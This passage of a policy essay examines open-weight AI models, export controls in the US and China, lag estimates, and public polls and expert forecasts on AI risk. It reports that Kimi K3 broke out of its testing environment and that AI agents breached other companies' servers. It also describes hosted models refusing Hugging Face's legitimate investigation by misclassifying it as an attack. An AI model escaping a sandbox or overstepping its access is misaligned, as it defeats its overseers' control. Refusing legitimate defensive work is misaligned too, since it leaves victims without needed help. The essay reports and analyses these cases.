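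The cost of hardware limits this freedom. Kimi K3 has at least two trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, its weights take up about a terabyte, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Most people therefore rent access from a hosting company, which can keep records and comply with court orders. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers focus on the firms that provide access. That would cover most ordinary use, but not a state agency or criminal group with its own machines.

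Volunteers can also host a model without a company. Since 2022, free software called Petals has let people pool their computers, with each computer running a few layers of the model and sending the result to the next. In its developers' tests, a model with 176 billion parameters produced only about one word or part of a word per second, and Kimi K3 is more than ten times that size. It is hard to tell how much people use such a network because it has no central log.

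Training can also be spread across many places. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines across three continents, using about 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations by the usual rule of thumb. The largest Chinese models of October 2026 took more than 300 times as many, roughly 2 × 10²⁵, according to estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Later decentralised runs have been larger, but the open models that worried governments in 2026 still came from companies with access to large data centres. Officials can find such companies and give them orders before they release a model.

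### How long a closed model keeps its lead

If an open model soon matches a closed one, withholding the closed one only delays public access to its capabilities. Several organisations have tried to measure that delay. Epoch AI, a research institute, compares models on an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares leading open and closed models on hacking tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assesses Chinese models one at a time, and The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports two of CAISI's estimates.

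| Source of the estimate | Open models | Ability | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | The best available | General | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | The best available | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
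| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The figures differ partly because Epoch AI's average covers whichever open model was best at the time, while CAISI looked at particular models. Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests, which may make it look closer to the leading models than it is. Epoch AI finds a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, so a lag measured on one skill may not hold for another. None of these figures is specific to biology.

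Downloadable models' four-month lag is a meaningful gap in capability. It averages 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But closed models' lead in hacking has shrunk. AISI measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025, and The Decoder reports that the institute has warned that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

AISI measures the lag of open models from the day a closed model is released, but a company may hold a model for months before releasing it, or never release it generally. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and still had not made it generally available in November. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November. This estimate is rough because an unusually large advance may take longer to copy.

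### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the full weights by 27 July. The National Law Review reports that K3 was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot itself says K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it did better than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

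Outsiders had eleven days to study Kimi K3 before its weights became public, but even the fast defenders in Commey's model needed two months on average to protect themselves. Kimi K3 also broke out of its testing environment during a test by AISI. Unlike some American models that summer, it did not try to breach other companies' websites, but researchers said the test showed that it lacked cybersecurity controls.

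British and American government evaluators thought Kimi K3 was less dangerous than its coding scores suggested. Webster cites their joint analysis, in which they rated the offensive hacking abilities of recent Chinese models as significantly behind. He infers that officials in Beijing, who could have stopped the release, did not consider the risk unacceptable.

Another Chinese company, Z.AI, took more precautions with GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the weights in August. This gave some defenders a head start. It is also consistent with the framework that Z.AI helped Tse and colleagues write, which describes the risks frankly. But the warnings could cover only flaws found before publication,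 and anyone can now use the model to look for more.

Misuse is harder to document for downloaded models than for hosted ones, because the evidence has to come from victims and investigators. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This is good evidence that criminals use open models, but it does not show how much the model helped, since the same hackers might have managed with other tools. Some of the attackers in Anthropic's reports, for example, used Claude despite its filters and logs.

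By November several Chinese companies had become more cautious. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba went further and released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Ding and Anderson give no test results showing how much ability Tencent and Moonshot removed. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that leaving material on offensive hacking out of the training data is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, though not a complete solution. O'Brien and colleagues found that the effects of filtering hold up comparatively well when users train a model further, so it suits open models better than training them to refuse.

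### An investigation that hosted models refused to help with

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face's staff asked advanced hosted models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to help reverse-engineer what the agents had done. The models' safeguards blocked the work, apparently because they misclassified the investigation as an attack. CBS News reports that Hugging Face then used open-weight models in the investigation.

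In this incident, over-refusal did harm when the victim most needed help. This supports the argument that defenders need a model whose provider cannot turn them away, and it weakens the assumption that restricting the strongest models mainly hinders attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the attack did not involve open weights, and treats the incident as evidence against keeping advanced AI inside a few companies.

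Managed access might have solved the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI give selected defenders models with fewer restrictions. A scheme that could approve a victim within an hour would have let Hugging Face use a stronger model than the open ones. But a small hospital is less likely than a famous AI company to get approval that quickly. Hugging Face also has a stake in the argument, since its business depends on people sharing open models.

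### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 alarmed American companies and officials because it nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), opposing broad restrictions. PPC Land (2026) reports that the letter had 77 signatories within three days, and the number later passed 230.

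The signatories argue that open models let universities and small businesses build on advanced AI without paying the highest prices, and let customers keep control of their data. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also fail or be stolen, and that relying on a handful of them would create a few points of failure for everyone. They also believe that defenders need abilities comparable to attackers', and that many independent researchers will find flaws that one company misses.

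Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would be useless, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead he proposed keeping advanced chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

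Amodei and the signatories agree on more than the headlines suggested, since both oppose a general ban and want targeted measures against unlawful copying. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei cites biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The signatories draw their examples mostly from software, where people can issue a fix in days. Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis of patches supports Amodei on biology and the signatories on software.

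Amodei does not say that developers should be barred from openly releasing a model that fails a safety test, though a mandatory test would achieve little otherwise. He mentions research on training models in separable parts, which might let a developer publish everything except the dangerous abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls Anthropic's statement ambiguous, since the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that is right, supporting harmless open models could soon mean opposing the best ones. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have the same duty as other companies to reduce foreseeable risks.

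Both sides also fear concentrated power, though in different hands. Amodei worries most about an authoritarian government having the strongest AI, which it could train in secret and never publish. Astral Codex Ten's author worries about dependence on companies, and compares people who own their AI to free farmers and people who rent it to serfs. The Fable 5 order is a concrete example of that risk. At a meeting of leaders in June, President Macron of France warned that if a country could switch off its AI overnight, that would hurt the economies that depend on it, and the American companies too. Downloading a model protects a user from such an order, but few users can afford the hardware to run the largest models.

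Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, which develops such models and also signed the letter. Anthropic earns its money by selling access to closed models, which compete with cheaper open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the administration's adviser David Sacks, think scrutiny of open models could lead to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. The article put OpenAI on Anthropic's side, but OpenAI signed the letter within days. Mishcon de Reya adds that Anthropic sells models to the American government, so it objects to the wrong state having powerful AI rather than to any state having it.

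### Waiting for the first disaster

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten expects that open models will eventually be too dangerous to allow, but he advises people worried about AI not to campaign for a ban yet. He thinks governments rarely act on a warning and nearly always act after an attack. He expects hacking to cause billions of dollars of damage first, and biological attacks with AI help to be small initially, because most past bioterrorists killed nobody. He predicts that governments will ban open models after the first such incident without being asked. Campaigners who tried sooner would probably lose, and would waste influence they need for dangers that come without warning.

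This may be sound political advice, but it has a serious gap as a safety plan because a ban after the first attack would not remove the models already in circulation. If the model behind a small attack could also support a large one, the government would be acting too late. Waiting works best if abilities improve in small steps, so that the models already published can do only moderate harm. The author also concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no attempted attack while models help only a little.

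### What Washington can still control

American export rules generally do not cover software published without restrictions on sharing it, with exceptions that include some encryption software. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule for model weights that followed this principle. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but did not control open weights, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

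The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. This was logical, since restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. Under this exemption, each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule before this could happen.

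A future licensing system would also have to deal with the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build speech protections into any licensing system anyway. The judge in Daniel Bernstein's case held that source code, which programmers write and read, is speech, but nobody can learn what a model will do by reading a trillion weights.

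Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the administration's voluntary safety review of new models exempts open-weight models from American companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. If the review is meant to improve safety, the exemption is backwards, because a developer can correct a hosted model after release but not every copy of an open one. The exemption makes more sense as an attempt to help American companies compete with Chinese ones. A commentary in Just Security supports that aim, arguing that ending American open releases would probably not slow China and would send users to Chinese models.

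Officials and legislators have focused on Chinese models instead. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not put any of the open-model companies on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, in response to the alleged distillation. A bill introduced that month would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's draft defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Department of Defense, covering models substantially derived from Chinese ones as well. Neither ban would stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

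### Beijing's proposed controls

China's government can stop a Chinese company from publishing model weights, but for a long time it preferred to encourage openness. According to Webster, the benefits to China include foreign users, prestige and pressure on expensive American rivals. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for open source and openness, but also for "security and controllability". Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches domestic networks closely. He thinks hacking against Chinese interests is a more likely cause.

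On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft covers the weights of the most advanced models and treats their deployment abroad as an export. Foreigners could still use the models through an app or website. By contrast, the US government had in June treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export.

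ChinaTalk reads the draft as covering any model that meets one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. In October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold, and only four had reached the size threshold. The Straits Times describes the tests somewhat differently, linking the size threshold to training on "important data", which Chinese regulators define by the harm a leak could do. On either reading, a developer could avoid the size threshold by building a slightly smaller model, but would find it harder to avoid a vague top-ten test.

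The draft is stricter about hacking. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. Defenders also use technology that discovers vulnerabilities, so the restriction would deprive foreign defenders, as well as attackers, of some help.

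Like the American rules, the draft exempts technology that is already public, so it could not affect Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The ministry also offered easier licensing for open-source technology. Since the day of the announcement, it has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies. How strictly officials apply these licences will probably matter more than the thresholds.

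### Slowing the next model

Neither government can recall a published model, so the remaining option is to slow the development of new ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk if they apply at the right points. The most obvious point is computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in foreign data centres, particularly in Southeast Asia. In November Washington announced that data centres would need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026).

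American companies have also made distillation harder. Zhou reports Anthropic's claim that its new defences cut the reasoning others could extract from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent, though they also lost the company some sales and disrupted honest customers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that the two measures together could leave Chinese models about nine months behind, up from three to six. Some Chinese laboratories deny that they relied on distillation.

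Another three to six months would help a hospital that is still installing patches. A longer lag would also delay criminals who depend on open models, without anyone having to find or delete a copy. However, the same controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to replace American chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was already training its next generation of Qwen models on its own chips.

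## Surveys of the public and forecasts by experts

A restriction works badly if people refuse to accept it, as happened when China blocked Instagram in 2014 and millions of users bypassed the block. Surveys can show which restrictions people consider legitimate, and forecasts can show what specialists expect, but neither can show whether a restriction works.

### Choosing which false posts to remove

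*Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from late 2021 that asked 2,564 Americans to imagine they were moderating social media. For each of 16 invented cases of someone posting falsehoods, respondents decided whether to remove the posts and whether to punish the account. The researchers randomly varied details such as the poster's party, the number of followers, any earlier offences and the harm that followed, to estimate how much each detail changed people's decisions.

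Respondents removed the posts in 71 per cent of cases involving Holocaust denial, 69 per cent involving denial of the 2020 election result, 66 per cent involving false claims about vaccines, and 58 per cent involving climate change denial. They suspended the account less often, in 35 to 51 per cent of cases, depending on the topic.

| Change in the case | Effect on removing the posts | Effect on suspending the account |
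|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial instead of climate change denial | +13 points | +16 points |
| Severe harm instead of none | +9 points | +19 points |
| Repeat offence instead of first offence | +4 points | +17 points |

The poster's identity and party had little effect on respondents' decisions. Whether the claim was completely false or only misleading also mattered little, although a moderator following Huemer's rule would consider both falsity and intent. Respondents may, however, have taken repetition as a sign of bad intent. They were also much more willing to restrict speech than Brandeis was. Severe harm raised removals by only 9 points, so most decisions must have favoured removal even when no harm followed.

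Democrats removed most posts on every topic. Republicans split almost evenly on vaccines and the election, mostly left climate change denial up, and clearly favoured removal only for Holocaust denial. Part of this gap comes from disagreement about facts, since 84 per cent of Democrats but only 32 per cent of Republicans rejected the claim that the election was stolen. But the parties still differed when Kozyreva and colleagues looked only at people with accurate beliefs. Neither party's supporters were harsher on accounts from the other side. *Illusory interparty disagreement*, a similar experiment on hate speech with 3,357 Americans in December 2023, found that Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on what to remove but did not know it.

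The researchers told respondents what harm the posts had caused, whereas a real moderator has to guess this in advance. Respondents also had no evidence on whether removing the posts would have prevented the harm. Studies of actual account removals provide only partial evidence on this.

People rarely choose contestation when a survey offers it as an alternative. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* describes an international survey in which only 14 per cent thought threats should stay online so that users could respond to them. Threats are a hard case for contestation, however, because replying to a threat does not make it less dangerous.

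### What people want AI to refuse

In April 2026 the polling company YouGov asked American adults whether "publicly available AI tools should or should not be allowed to" do various things. The table uses the wording in YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) and omits people who were unsure or preferred not to answer.

| Use | Should be allowed | Should not be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| "Provide instructions for making illegal drugs" | 4% | 86% |
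| "Generate hate speech against protected groups" | 5% | 85% |
| "Provide instructions for making weapons" | 7% | 76% |
| "Recommend how people should vote" | 8% | 73% |
| "Provide medical information without providing definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans" | 27% | 54% |
| "Offer advice on investments and finance" | 39% | 34% |

Democrats and Republicans differ much less here than they did over false posts. When YouGov asked the same question in January (*Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026), 89 per cent of Democrats and 80 per cent of Republicans opposed instructions for making weapons, while 74 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans opposed voting recommendations.

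The answers on medicine suggest that people are stricter when polled than in their own use of AI. More than half would forbid AI tools from giving even general medical information, yet in the same April survey, 30 per cent had used AI for health advice and another 22 per cent would consider it. A company that followed the poll literally would turn away many of its customers. The question about weapons is very broad, since it could cover anything from a hunting bow to a nerve agent.

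Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people put questions to chatbots while imagining either a harmless or a malicious motive. For example, a participant might ask how companies prevent network intrusions, either as a security specialist or as a would-be hacker. Participants then rated each reply from 1 to 7, including on the question "How appropriate was the chatbot's response from an ethical standpoint?" Full answers averaged 5.96 and flat refusals 3.60. The motive made almost no difference to the ratings, so people often preferred a full answer even when they were playing someone with bad intentions.

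The experiment is better evidence about over-refusal than about whether they would want a chatbot to supply the toxin recipe. The questions were mild, such as how vaccines work, and a full answer could do little harm.

The best-liked alternative to a full answer was a vague reply that left out anything a person could act on, without saying so. It averaged 5.34 for ethical appropriateness and cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. It works by hiding the restriction, which is what worried Ball and Hackemann about censorship, though companies may still find it tempting.

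### Who should set the limits

People also seem to judge the same words more harshly when a machine writes them. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a research group that surveyed 33 countries in October 2024, found majorities in favour of free speech in every country, but strong support for letting governments and companies restrict generative AI. Jacob Mchangama, who runs the group, told Latham that most Americans would allow people to insult the flag, but far fewer would allow AI-generated content that does so. Reason reports that only 21.5 per cent of American respondents tolerated sensitive AI-generated content such as fake videos of politicians, and 53 per cent supported government regulation.

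Americans also distrust the officials who would enforce such rules. In *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025), a poll by the free-speech organisation FIRE, 81 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that officials would abuse rules on AI election content to suppress criticism. The title overstates the main result, since 47 per cent put protecting political speech first and 41 per cent, a figure FIRE reports elsewhere, put protection from misinformation first.

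Companies do somewhat better in polls. In February 2026 Anthropic was in a public dispute with the US Department of Defense over its refusal to allow its AI to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a poll of 1,976 adults by the think tank ITIF, found that 67 per cent thought technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees. When YouGov (2026) asked in March about military use, 44 per cent thought AI companies should be able to restrict it and 25 per cent thought the military should be able to use the tools as it likes. Respondents may have disliked the disputed uses, so these polls are weak evidence that the public would back a company that refused to help biologists.

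### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) collected estimates from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change under various conditions.

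| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The experts therefore expected the two safeguards together to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The first would require the most capable models to keep their weights closed and resist attempts to bypass their refusals. The second would require companies that make DNA to check both customers and orders. The combined figure does not show how much each safeguard contributes, which matters because capable open models are already in circulation. DNA screening could still catch someone who used a downloaded model, but a rule about closed weights would come too late for that model.

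All these numbers are judgements, because nobody has observed enough epidemics of this kind to calculate a rate. Further observation will not soon show which estimate is right. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that will be consistent with every estimate in the table. Even if the true risk were 1.5 per cent a year, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of 200 years without one.

Most of the experts also wrongly thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and a partner organisation found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The 1.5 per cent risk that the experts forecast if AI reached this level may not apply to o3, because those who thought the achievement was years away may have treated it as a sign of much greater practical ability than o3 actually had.

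### How the forecasters changed their minds

A second panel makes that explanation more plausible. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about Hong and colleagues' 2025 laboratory trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. By then o3 had passed the virology test, yet this panel's median estimate of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The panels had different members, and the second counted outbreaks that cost at least a trillion dollars as well as those that killed 100,000 people. Even so, a fivefold rise in risk should have been visible in the second panel's estimate.

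Panel members disagreed widely around the median. A quarter put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times higher. A government considering a restriction could justify very different policies by choosing which experts to rely on.

Most of the panel expected AI to help the novices far more than it did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast that 40 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters' median was 16 per cent, and about 5 per cent actually did. The panel had only 17 virologists, so the ranking of the groups could be partly luck, but the result is at least a reason not to assume that virologists are the best judges of what novices can do with AI.

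Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. But their median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. Forecasts like these are useful because people commit to what would change their minds before they know the result.

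### Experts on dangerous capabilities and on publication

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. Dangerous capabilities, including weapons development and hacking, tied for the highest average severity. On average, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from such capabilities within five years at 21.5 per cent if companies and governments carried on as usual, and at more than 10 per cent with practical precautions in place.

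This is far higher than a biological risk of 0.3 per cent a year, which comes to about 1.5 per cent over five years. Much of the gap may come from differences in the questions. Saeri and colleagues counted financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, so a single cyberattack could qualify, and their category covers all dangerous capabilities, not just biological ones. They also report averages, which a few very worried experts can raise, while the biological forecasts are medians.

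The Delphi panel rated developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, as most responsible for dealing with the risks, and users and the public as most vulnerable. This supports giving both companies and governments a role in restricting dangerous capabilities, but it does not establish which should prevail when they disagree, as they did over Fable 5.

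Surveys of researchers' views on restricting their own publications are older and less specific. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues reported a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. A strong majority thought that institutions should review research for possible harms before publication. But agreeing to a review is easier than accepting a decision to withhold one's work, and the 20 researchers whom Leibowicz and colleagues polled in 2019 disagreed about how much to restrict. Both surveys predate models that can find serious software flaws, so they are a poor guide to what researchers would accept in 2026.

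### Where the public and the experts differ

The public and experts both worry about weapons. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll by the campaign group Demand Progress, found in September 2025 that 63 per cent of American adults thought AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" within a few years. But the question gave both weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples, so someone who expected only blackmail would also have answered yes. The result therefore cannot be compared with a forecast of epidemics.

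The public and experts differ more clearly in their priorities. Americans are at least as united against AI-written hate speech as against weapons instructions, and nearly three-quarters would forbid voting advice. The Delphi panel ranked false information among the five most severe risks, but rated dangerous capabilities higher. The public therefore wants to restrict harmful ideas about as strongly as toxin recipes, although only the ideas can be answered with arguments. A company that based its rules on opinion polls would also put a lot of effort into restricting opinions.

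The public polls and expert forecasts also cover different measures. Pollsters mostly ask what a chatbot should be allowed to say, without distinguishing hosted models from downloaded ones. The biological forecasters also considered keeping model weights closed and screening DNA orders. A large majority against chatbots giving weapons instructions does not show that people would give up open models, or pay more for DNA, to prevent it.
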